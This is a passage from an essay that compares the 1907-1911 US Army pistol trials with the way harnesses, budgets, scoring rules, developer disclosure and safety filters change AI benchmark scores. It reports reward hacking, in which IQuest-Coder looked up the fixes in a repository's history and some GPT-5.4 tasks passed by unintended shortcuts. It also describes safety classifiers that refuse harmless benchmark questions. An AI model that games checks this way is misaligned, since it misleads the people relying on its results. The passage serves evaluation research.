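Savage soon changed its mind. According to Brower, it agreed in August 1907 to make the pistols for $65 each, compared with Colt's price of $25, and signed a contract in October. The Luger was still under consideration in the summer of 1907, when Crozier wrote in his annual report that it "may also receive further trial".

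Hans Tauscher, DWM's representative in the United States, wrote to the Army that he could not accept an order for 200 pistols and 100,000 cartridges. Ron Wood, a LugerForum moderator, quotes the letter, and Land of Borchardt dates the refusal to 16 April 1908. The order included cartridges, so the Army was apparently willing to get ammunition from DWM for a trial despite the board's worry about powder.

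Brower instead says that DWM withdrew first and that this gave Savage its second chance. If the April 1908 date is right, DWM's letter came too late to explain Savage's return, because Savage had signed its contract six months earlier. DWM may have made its reluctance known informally before Savage signed.

Tauscher's letter, as Wood quotes it, gives no reason, so later writers have supplied several. Brower and Beetle, a collector who writes about early pistols, both point to the simplest, the cost of tooling up to make a .45 Luger. Savage's behaviour makes this believable. It first refused for lack of resources and later charged more than two and a half times Colt's price, even though it could use some of the new tooling for a smaller pistol it planned to sell to the public. DWM had no comparable market for a .45, and no promise that the Army would order more than 200.

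DWM also had better business elsewhere. In the letter, Tauscher pointed out that the German army and navy and six other governments had adopted the Luger in smaller calibres. Land of Borchardt says that collectors generally connect Luger's hurry to get home in January 1907 with negotiations for the large German army contract, though that link is a guess.

The cartridge may have contributed. A LugerForum member who posted copies of the Army's correspondence says that DWM and Savage both resisted the tolerances the United States had set for the .45 so that it could make its own ammunition. DWM also had little reason to spend money on a calibre it disliked. It offered a 9 mm cartridge with two bullets instead, and Luger wrote a long letter arguing that the Army did not need a .45.

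Others suspect that the contest was fixed for Colt. Brower reports a theory that DWM saw itself as a "straw man", and Beetle attributes the suspicion to Luger himself, but neither writer cites a letter from DWM or Luger that makes the accusation. Colt did have advantages, including a cartridge derived from its own. The Army's attempt to buy 200 Lugers counts against the theory, although a believer could answer that a fixed contest needs a credible loser. The expense of a small order and plenty of work from other governments explain DWM's refusal well enough.

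### From the field trial to a common cartridge

The service test turned out much as Crozier had predicted. Colt shipped its pistols in March 1908. According to Buffaloe, the sears (the catches that hold the hammer back) broke regularly because Colt had not hardened them properly, firing pins broke, and the pistols often failed to feed or eject. Pressing hard on the grip safety could also fire the gun. Colt took the pistols back in small lots during 1909 to modify them.

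Savage had a worse start. Its pistols reached Springfield in November 1908, and the armory sent them back. Brower says the main reason was that the safety lever lacked "Fire" and "Safe" markings, while the NRA Museum's *The Galleries* describes numerous manufacturing defects, jams and ejected live rounds. A full set of 200 did not arrive until March 1909.

Brower attributes the poor reports from the cavalry mostly to soldiers who preferred their revolvers. That preference might explain harsh reports, but it doesn't explain the broken sears. The board had been right that months of use would uncover faults an armory trial had missed. The field trial was a weak comparison, though, because the Colts and the Savages went to different regiments and no troops with revolvers served as a baseline.

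The decisive comparison came in March 1911, again at Springfield. Last Stand on Zombie Island's *The 1907 U.S. Army Pistol Trials* reprints a digest of the results. This time both pistols fired the same ammunition, recently made by Union Metallic, with a 230-grain bullet and a muzzle velocity of 800 feet per second. Each fired 6,000 rounds in the endurance test. The shooters fired 100 rounds from one pistol while the other cooled, and they cleaned and oiled both after every 1,000 rounds.

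The Colt fired all 6,000 rounds without a malfunction, apart from a magazine that slipped because of operator error. Brower counts 31 malfunctions and five broken parts for the Savage, which lost to the Colt. The Savage had still become fairly reliable, with about one malfunction in every 200 rounds, roughly the rate of the best revolver in 1907.

In the first thousand rounds of the test, the Savage had no more trouble than the Colt. Most of the Savage's failures came in the last thousand, including 14 in which the bolt did not return fully. The Luger's 1907 trial lasted just over a thousand rounds, and a test of that length might not have shown any difference in reliability between the Savage and the Colt.

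Using one cartridge did not make the contest perfectly neutral. Union Metallic had developed the original commercial round with Colt, and the board tested only one pistol from each company. But Savage had four years to adapt its design, and the shared ammunition removed the main excuse from 1907. The officers also examined every cartridge that misfired in the Savage and found no defects, so the pistol was probably at fault. They recommended the Colt, and the Army adopted it as the Model 1911.

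## How harness, budget and scoring change an AI score

In 1911 the Army gave both pistols the same cartridges, so any difference in stoppages probably came from the pistols. Testers can measure how much a test condition affects an AI model's score by doing the opposite, keeping the model fixed and changing only that condition. The effects they have found range from a few percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance, to most of the scoring scale.

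### Prompts and sampling settings

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. It is about as simple as an AI evaluation gets, but testers run it in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, compared four widely used software libraries and found that each used a different prompt. One includes an instruction to think step by step, another requires a last line in a fixed format, and a third adds little to the question except a request for a letter. Some also describe the model as a helpful assistant.

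The libraries also differ in their default temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often. The four defaults were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got average scores from 74 to 80 per cent. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single version varied about as much. If the true score is 77 per cent, chance alone can give a run of 198 questions a standard deviation of up to three points, so a six-point spread across several runs is unremarkable. A real effect of two points could still have gone undetected. To detect it reliably, a tester would need about 7,000 answers under each setting, or about 35 runs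 of the full question set.

Other settings matter far more. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has an optional "thinking" mode, off by default, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers. With thinking on, it scored 7.9 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, because on 93 per cent of them it repeated itself until it reached a limit of 32,768 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then edited a tiny fraction of the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and the score rose to 48.1 per cent. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52 per cent with thinking off and the same token limit. Switching thinking off raised the score about as much as the edit did, so the sixfold rise need not reflect a gain in mathematical ability.

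Outsiders who test an open model often rent it from a hosting company, and in Epoch AI's tests the choice of host changed the GPQA Diamond score of every model it tried. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent on the best hosts and below 40 on the worst. Some hosts rejected requests when they were busy, and others returned empty answers or cut them off below the advertised length. In one case an intermediary failed to pass on the reasoning setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

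These gaps are partly due to scoring. In this experiment, Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, whereas for its regular benchmarks it tries to resolve such errors before publishing a score. A model on a bad host can therefore seem to lack knowledge when its answers never arrived.

### Repeated attempts

A tester can let a model answer the same question several times and then combine the answers. The simplest way is a majority vote. Let p be the chance that one try is right, and suppose that the tries are independent. On a question with two possible answers, the chance that most of n tries are right (with n odd, to avoid ties) is

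P(majority right) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n tries are the right ones. The other common rule gives credit if any of k tries succeeds:

P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 60 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would score 60 per cent on average if it had one try per question. It would score 68 per cent if the tester required a majority of five tries to be right, which is the sum of the chances of exactly three right answers (34.6 per cent), four (25.9) and five (7.8). It would score 99 per cent if one right answer in five were enough, and 8 per cent if all five had to be right.

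The 99 per cent means very little on a question with two possible answers, because random guessing would score 97 per cent under the same rule. Credit for any success in k tries makes sense when the user can recognise the success, as a programmer can when a test suite passes on the third attempt. Knowing that one of five conflicting answers is probably right does not help a user who cannot tell which one it is.

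Both formulas also apply to one question at a time, and a benchmark mixes easy questions with hard ones. If a model always gets 60 questions right and always gets the other 40 wrong, its score stays at 60 per cent under either rule. Voting can also lower a score. If a model gets a question right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five answers is right 32 per cent of the time, because voting favours the model's usual answer, which is wrong.

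Developers do publish scores that allow several attempts at each task. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a GPT-6 Astra score of 99.2 per cent "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, a single-try score of about 70 per cent would produce that figure. If the model solved the same 99.2 per cent of tasks on every attempt, its single-try score would also be 99.2 per cent. The actual single-try score could be anywhere between the two, so the published number is hard to compare with a rival's score on one attempt.

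### What the harness keeps and what it throws away

A language model doesn't retain anything between requests, so the harness has to send it the relevant history each time. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a task with hundreds of steps, the history outgrows the window and the harness has to drop some of it.

One method, rolling truncation, deletes the oldest messages. It is simple, but it may delete findings the model still needs. Compaction replaces the history with a summary, which usually keeps the main findings but can leave out a detail that matters later. A third method stores the complete history outside the context window and lets the model search it with code.

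Harnesses also differ in whether they allow retries. If a command fails or a request times out, one harness may end the task, while another returns the error and lets the model try again. The difference builds up quickly over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. Without retries, it finishes the task 36 per cent of the time. With one retry for each failed step, it finishes 95 per cent of the time, provided that the harness notices each failure and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. The gain is much smaller if the model makes the same mistake twice.

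On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. The programming interface that connects the harness to the model can also affect the score. On tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point gap between scores obtained through its own interface and through the one most testers use.

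### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

The clearest example so far comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking puzzle games with no instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests, released it in March 2026. At each turn the model receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the goal and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time.

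In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems that the company's staff found in the official harness when they read through some of the model's attempts. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. As a result of both problems, the model kept having to work out the game again.

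OpenAI then ran the same model in a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction. The score rose to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives one result for the two changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. By September, the organization was publishing two scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, these features are retained reasoning and compaction, the same two as in July.

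OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent without it (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Faisal also gives standard scores for two competitors. The adapter scores below for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the harness. Its figures for Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match the adapter scores Faisal gives, so its figure for Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score too.

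| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points on the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two points with the adapters. The two-point lead is weak evidence, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run and all three models are close to the maximum. Still, a different company's model comes first in each column, much as the Luger's rank in 1907 depended on the cartridge.

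Anyone willing to pay for the tokens can run the adapted setup on the 25 public games, because retained reasoning and compaction are both options in OpenAI's public programming interface and ARC Prize publishes its test code. The scores in the table are harder to repeat because they come from a semi-private set of games, which ARC Prize shows only to model providers that agree not to retain them. The tester also can't read the reasoning that the harness returns to the model at each step.

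ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which score is fair. ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface allows a like-for-like comparison, and that a truly general AI should cope with it. OpenAI argues that its models train with retained reasoning and run that way in its products, so a test without it measures something no customer uses. OpenAI has a good point about its own models, and the table suggests that the standard harness hurts some models more than others, since Argon lost 48 points on it and Fable 5.2 lost about 16. But a buyer who plans to use several companies' models in one piece of software would learn more from the standard scores.

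Epoch AI warns that developers who customise a harness for each model may end up tuning it to improve the score on a particular benchmark. This is less of a concern for OpenAI's two settings, because the company already used them in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex.

It applies more to harnesses that outsiders have built for ARC-AGI-3 itself. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.33 per cent with the official one.

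Part of that gain came from a second try. The team ran every game once, reran those that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result for each. Keeping the better of two runs raises the average score even if nothing else changes. For example, a game that is equally likely to score 60 or 80 averages 70 on one run and 75 under this rule. But the second try can't explain most of an 82-point gain. If the official score of 13 per cent meant a 13 per cent chance of a perfect result on each game, two tries would raise it to about 24 per cent.

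Readers can easily mistake a change of harness for progress between models. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the September model, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9 per cent and doesn't mention the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize published the standard score, 62.7 per cent, on the same day. The previous model's official score on the semi-private games was 7.8 per cent. If the standard harness stayed the same over the summer, the new model accounts for 55 points of the increase and the change of harness for the other 37.

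### Budget

A larger budget usually helps on tasks where the system can check its progress. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured this effect on a cyber range, a practice network that a system tries to break into over many steps. When the institute raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59 per cent, according to OpenAI, and was still rising at the highest limit.

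OpenAI's summary doesn't define that percentage. It is more naturally read as a relative gain, which would raise a score of 20 to about 32. If it meant percentage points, 20 would become 79. "Up to" means the figure is the largest gain the institute saw, and the typical gain may have been much smaller. Scores clearly rose with the token budget, and because the curve had not levelled off at 100 million tokens, the result there is a lower bound on what the systems could do.

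More tokens don't help a system that wastes them. Under a higher limit, the Qwen model that was stuck in loops would have kept repeating itself, and the run would have cost more.

Many models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they act and so is a kind of budget. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels in each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
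|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Changing the effort level changed the score by as much as 45 points on the standard harness, but by only three with the adapter. Testers who had each tried only one of these setups would have reached opposite conclusions about whether effort matters much for this model. Because the effect of one condition can depend on another, testers cannot predict the result of changing several at once from a list of their separate effects.

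The highest reasoning effort cost the least in both harnesses, probably because a model that works out the rules early needs fewer moves, and each move is another paid request. The 18-point lead of no reasoning over low effort on the standard harness is harder to explain, though some of it may be luck, since each level was run only once.

A spending limit would have favoured the adapter harness over the standard one. All twelve of these runs cost more than the $10,000 cap in ARC Prize's testing policy. A $20,000 limit would have let four of the adapter runs finish and none of the standard ones. Two testers using different harnesses could therefore report scores even further apart under a $20,000 limit than if both let the model play to the end.

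OpenAI recommends that testers also consider the expected cost of a success where success can be measured over repeated attempts. If each attempt costs $50 and 5 per cent of attempts succeed, a success takes 20 attempts and costs $1,000 on average. Despite the low score, $1,000 may be a bargain for a result that would take an expert a month.

### Scoring

The scoring rule can change a model's result even when its answers stay the same. For GPQA Diamond, a short program usually searches the model's reply for the letter of its answer, and a right answer in an unexpected format may count as wrong. A second model often marks free-form answers, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of marker can have a sizable effect on the score. A refusal normally counts as a failure. Testers also have to decide how to count tasks that never ran properly. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified,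 infrastructure trouble limited it to 477 of the 500 problems. A model that solved 70 per cent of those 477 would score about 67 per cent if the missing 23 counted as failures.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule takes away credit for extra moves, so a score of 38 per cent doesn't mean that a model finished 38 per cent of the games. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent.

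The hardest cases are those where a model passes the automatic checks without doing the work. IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, beat much larger models on SWE-bench. A developer then found that the test environment contained each project's full version history, including the later changes that fixed the faults, and the model had looked up the answers there. According to The Decoder, the model got a lot of attention in the days before anyone noticed the problem.

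Testers use the term "reward hacking" when a system gets credit through a shortcut that the task's author didn't intend. METR measures how long human experts take on a range of tasks, records which ones a model completes, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed at a chosen rate, such as half the time. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and when METR counted only the legitimate ones, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

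Both figures come from the same runs, so the model, harness and budget were the same. The lower figure is better for most purposes, since an employer who hands over a long task wants the work done, not a way round the checks. It may still underestimate the model's ability. A model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there, and removing the success treats it as though it couldn't. Reviewers also have to judge what the task's author would have allowed, which the instructions don't always make clear. Closing the shortcuts and running those tasks again would settle whether the model could solve them honestly.

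## Which test conditions outsiders cannot obtain

If the 1907 board had named the powder Luger wanted, an American armory would have known what to look for but still could not have bought any in the United States. Outsiders who try to repeat an AI developer's evaluation run into both problems. Sometimes the developer has left out a setting it could have reported in one more sentence of its announcement, and sometimes the evaluation requires something no description can replace, such as a model that only the company can run.

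| Obstacle | What the outsider lacks | Would publication remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed settings | The number of attempts, prompts, tools and limits | Yes |
| Unavailable model | The version that produced the score | Only publication of the model itself |
| Safeguards | The model's own answers to questions that filters block | No, though logs would show which answers are missing |
| Terms of use | A way to run a private test without handing over the questions | No, and publishing the questions would spoil the test |
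| Cost | The money and time to repeat the runs | No, though transcripts would let others check the scoring |

### Settings that developers change or leave out

OpenAI changed how it scored its models on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. For o1 it took a majority vote over 64 answers to each question, and for o3 a vote over eight, both without tools. By GPT-5 it seems to have dropped the vote and let the model use tools. It warned readers in a footnote not to compare scores with and without tools directly.

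The number of tries in a vote can greatly affect the score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers tend to scatter and the right one can win with far less than half the votes. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30 per cent of the time and its most common wrong answer 20 per cent of the time, and spreads the rest thinly over many other numbers. A vote over eight tries succeeds about 62 per cent of the time, if a random draw settles ties, and a vote over 64 about 87 per cent. An outsider who didn't know the number of tries could get a very different score from the developer's with the same model and the same questions.

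Anthropic's method on SWE-bench Verified also kept changing. The company tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 software faults and gave it three tools. For Claude 4 it ran all 500, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged the score over 25 trials, then used only five for Opus 4.7. Using fewer trials makes a score noisier but doesn't raise or lower it on average. Turning reasoning on probably does raise it, so some of the apparent progress from Claude 4 to Opus 4.6 may come from that setting.

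Readers can make these comparisons because the two companies reported the details, which published results often omit. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature, the token limit or the prompt. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the outsiders' records included these settings 16.6 per cent of the time and the developers' never did. Developers probably disclose more than this suggests, because the collection relies on automatic converters and volunteers, who may have missed settings published elsewhere.

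Papers that introduce benchmarks also omit test conditions. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) covers eight benchmarks for agents, models that act over many steps with tools. None of the eight papers gave the cost of running the models or fully specified the harness, the tools and control software used to run them. Seven described the harness but didn't identify the exact software environment, which they could have done by publishing a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the files.

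Developers also choose which results to show. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. They found 231 benchmarks. Only one developer highlighted each of 146 of these (63.2 per cent), and 89 appeared in only one release. Even AIME 2025, the most popular, appeared in fewer than half the announcements. Developers had made or helped to make 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models. A reader who wants to compare two companies' models will often find no common test, and then has to run one or both models.

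That study covered press releases and company blogs but not the longer technical documents, where developers describe more of their methods. It is therefore good evidence of what companies advertise but weaker evidence of what they disclose.

Haste explains some of the gaps. A company that planned ten trials may lose a few to broken infrastructure shortly before a launch and report five to avoid delaying the release. Trade secrecy is a weak justification for most of the other gaps, since a rival learns almost nothing from a sampling temperature or a number of attempts. A developer has a better reason to keep secret a harness that took months to build, but it could still publish a second score from a plain harness that anyone can use.

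Outsiders can often use a setting once they know about it, as with the two that tripled OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to every user of a company's programming interface (API) and were not developed for the benchmark. He also wants developers to report them clearly, along with the cost.

### Models that outsiders cannot run

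A full description of the settings does not help someone who has a different model. Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, and its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said in an interview that the results had been "fudged a little bit". According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores. Anyone who ran a single Llama 4 model on all the benchmarks would have been trying to reproduce scores that came from more than one model.

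Other results come from models that most people are not allowed to use. Anthropic reported scores of 84 to 93 per cent on the programming benchmark ProgramBench for Claude Mythos 5, which it supplies to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The public version, Claude Fable 5, has the same underlying model, but its filters block the ProgramBench tasks, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An outsider who ran the benchmark on Fable 5 would get refusals, or, with the fallback turned on, answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 79 to 88 per cent, which overlaps with the Mythos 5 range, so the outsider might wrongly believe that they had reproduced the Mythos 5 result.

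Outsiders can also lose access to a public model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and soon suspended access to it and a second model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal on 12 June, and that the models returned on 1 July. During those weeks nobody could have started a new public test, even if Anthropic had published more about its methods.

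Fable 5 changed somewhat between its June release and its re-release. Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work, measured the June version at 65.5 per cent on APEX-SWE, its software engineering benchmark. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives 54.8 per cent for the re-release. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks in which the model diagnoses faults from records of running software, where its score fell from 69.7 to 50.3 per cent. Its score on tasks in which it connects software systems fell by only two points.

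Mercor blames a new cybersecurity filter that flags more harmless debugging requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. Its other results support that explanation. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of legal, banking and consulting work, the score barely changed, from 43.6 to 43.3 per cent. It would probably have fallen more if the underlying model had become weaker. The name "Claude Fable 5" therefore did not fully identify what Mercor had tested. A report would also need to give the date or, preferably, a version number for the safeguards.

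### Claude Fable 5 and its safeguards

Fable 5's filters had caused trouble for testers from the first day. These filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead. Most evaluators used the API, which refused flagged requests unless the tester had turned on a fallback to Opus 4.8.

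Anthropic promised to inform users of every fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch, reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the notice in a separate log. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Three Stakeholders, One Safeguard Update* adds that on 11 June Anthropic made the fallback visible and gave API users machine-readable refusal codes. Someone who tested the model on launch day could therefore have had less information about a fallback than someone who tested it two days later.

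The company expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Testers saw much higher rates because benchmarks contain many more hard science and hacking questions than ordinary use does. They had to decide how to treat questions that Fable 5 had not answered, and they did not all make the same choice.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, helped Anthropic evaluate Fable 5 before its release. It left the fallback on and counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's score. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, with 64.9 points, and the fallback occurred in about 8 per cent of the tasks. Fable 5 also came first on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with 53 per cent, and Opus 4.8 handled 9 per cent of the questions.

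Vals AI, another independent tester, also ran the model with the fallback because of the many refusals. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA, the science benchmark, among the four tests most affected. Vals AI then published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent with the fallback and 55.56 per cent without it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this moved the model from second place to 94th. The effect is barely visible in Vals AI's overall index, which fell from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent.

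The gap of 37.6 points between those two figures consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the 93.18 per cent score. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6 per cent of the questions, but no more than 44.4 per cent, because it answered 55.56 per cent correctly. It was therefore right on 89 to 100 per cent of the questions it did answer.

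The score of 55.56 is accurate for a customer who uses the API with no fallback and gets no answer when the filter triggers. The 93.18 applies to a customer who has turned the fallback on and doesn't care which model replies. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 can do. Anthropic's figure was 94 per cent, as thezvi reports. If the company measured it without the classifiers, the outside score of 93.18 looks like a close reproduction but came from a different system.

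*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which describes a benchmark of long professional tasks, used a more informative method. It reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks, sometimes partway through, and it separates the tasks Fable 5 finished alone from those Opus 4.8 took over. On the tasks it finished alone, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent, compared with 23.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 for Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on the tasks Opus 4.8 took over and 22.0 per cent overall.

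These numbers are slightly inconsistent. If 35 per cent of the tasks had passed to Opus 4.8, the combined rate would be about 21.0, and a rate of 22.0 implies a share nearer 15 per cent. The evaluators may have counted refusals and scores over different sets of tasks. The method is still good because it compares models on the same tasks, although it can't show how Fable 5 would have done on the tasks it was not allowed to finish.

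*Claude's Benchmark Problems* goes too far in concluding that the safeguards made direct measurement of Fable 5's capabilities impossible, since the tasks the model finished alone directly measure some of them. The unmeasured capabilities, in biology and cybersecurity, are the ones that people worried about misuse would most like an outsider to check.

The next version had the same problem. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.02 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, and 79.03 per cent if tasks that used a fallback count as failures. LatchBio tested the same model on biology and found that, on most of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun the analysis, typically after four commands. A tester can't remove such tasks in advance by reading the questions, because the model may trigger the filter only when it opens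 the data.

### Anthropic's case for the filters

Anthropic argues that models of this class could give real help to attackers, and that a question useful to a biologist can be dangerous from someone else. It used to block only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but widened the range because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, without any training for the task, they beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Researchers use that virus in gene therapy, but Anthropic points out that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

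This is a good reason not to give everyone the unfiltered model, but a weaker reason to block a benchmark like GPQA, whose questions and answers have been available for years. An attacker gains nothing from watching a model choose the right letter. Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise. It says that it accepted overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model sooner, and that it hopes to narrow them. The filter blocked the benchmark questions mostly because it could not distinguish them from dangerous ones.

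Anthropic also seems to have meant what it said about the level of risk. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that when the company released Claude Opus 5 in July, it let the model answer biology and chemistry questions because it considered that model less dangerous in those fields. A company that wanted only to frustrate testers would have had no reason to make this distinction.

Its third category, copying, is harder to judge. A rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says this could spread dangerous abilities to systems without safeguards. Anthropic would also lose its lead, so its safety argument also supports protecting its trade secrets. But a test of a few hundred questions yields very little training material, so the argument is a weak reason to restrict evaluators.

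None of these reasons prevents a developer from publishing how many questions its filters blocked on each benchmark, or the score with and without the filters. But publishing the unfiltered answers to dangerous questions would do the harm that the filters exist to prevent, so outsiders can check those answers only through some form of restricted access.

### When the evaluator has the secret

As another condition of using Fable 5, Anthropic would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days. Many business customers had previously used its models with no data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. The company promised not to train on the data, to log all human access and to delete nearly all of the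 data after 30 days.

The 30-day rule clashed with ARC Prize's ban on retaining its semi-private questions, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 at launch. Some other evaluators also held back their private prompts.

In this case Anthropic had the model and ARC Prize had the questions, so Anthropic could not produce the missing score alone either, no matter how much it spent. In 1907 the maker had the scarce cartridges, but the board could not have kept sand or targets from him.

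Anthropic and ARC Prize both had sensible reasons. A rule against misuse is easier to evade if it has exceptions, though an exception for a known nonprofit that sends a fixed set of puzzles would have done Anthropic little harm. ARC Prize already accepts that sending questions to outside companies may leak a few of them over time. But leaked questions can't be made secret again, even if the developer changes its retention rule the next day.

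Publishing ARC Prize's private questions would let anyone run them, but it would make things worse because developers could train on them, and the scores would no longer measure how well a model handles something new. Negotiation may work better. ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, so the retention rule evidently did not keep the model off its older tests permanently. It lists no score for Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

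When test questions are private, outsiders must also trust whatever the evaluator and the developer have agreed. OpenAI used FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. OpenAI had paid to have the benchmark created, and *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that the company and the evaluator had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the o3 announcement. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions. Publishing the arrangement earlier would not have let anyone else run the test, but readers could have taken it into account.

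### What a re-run costs

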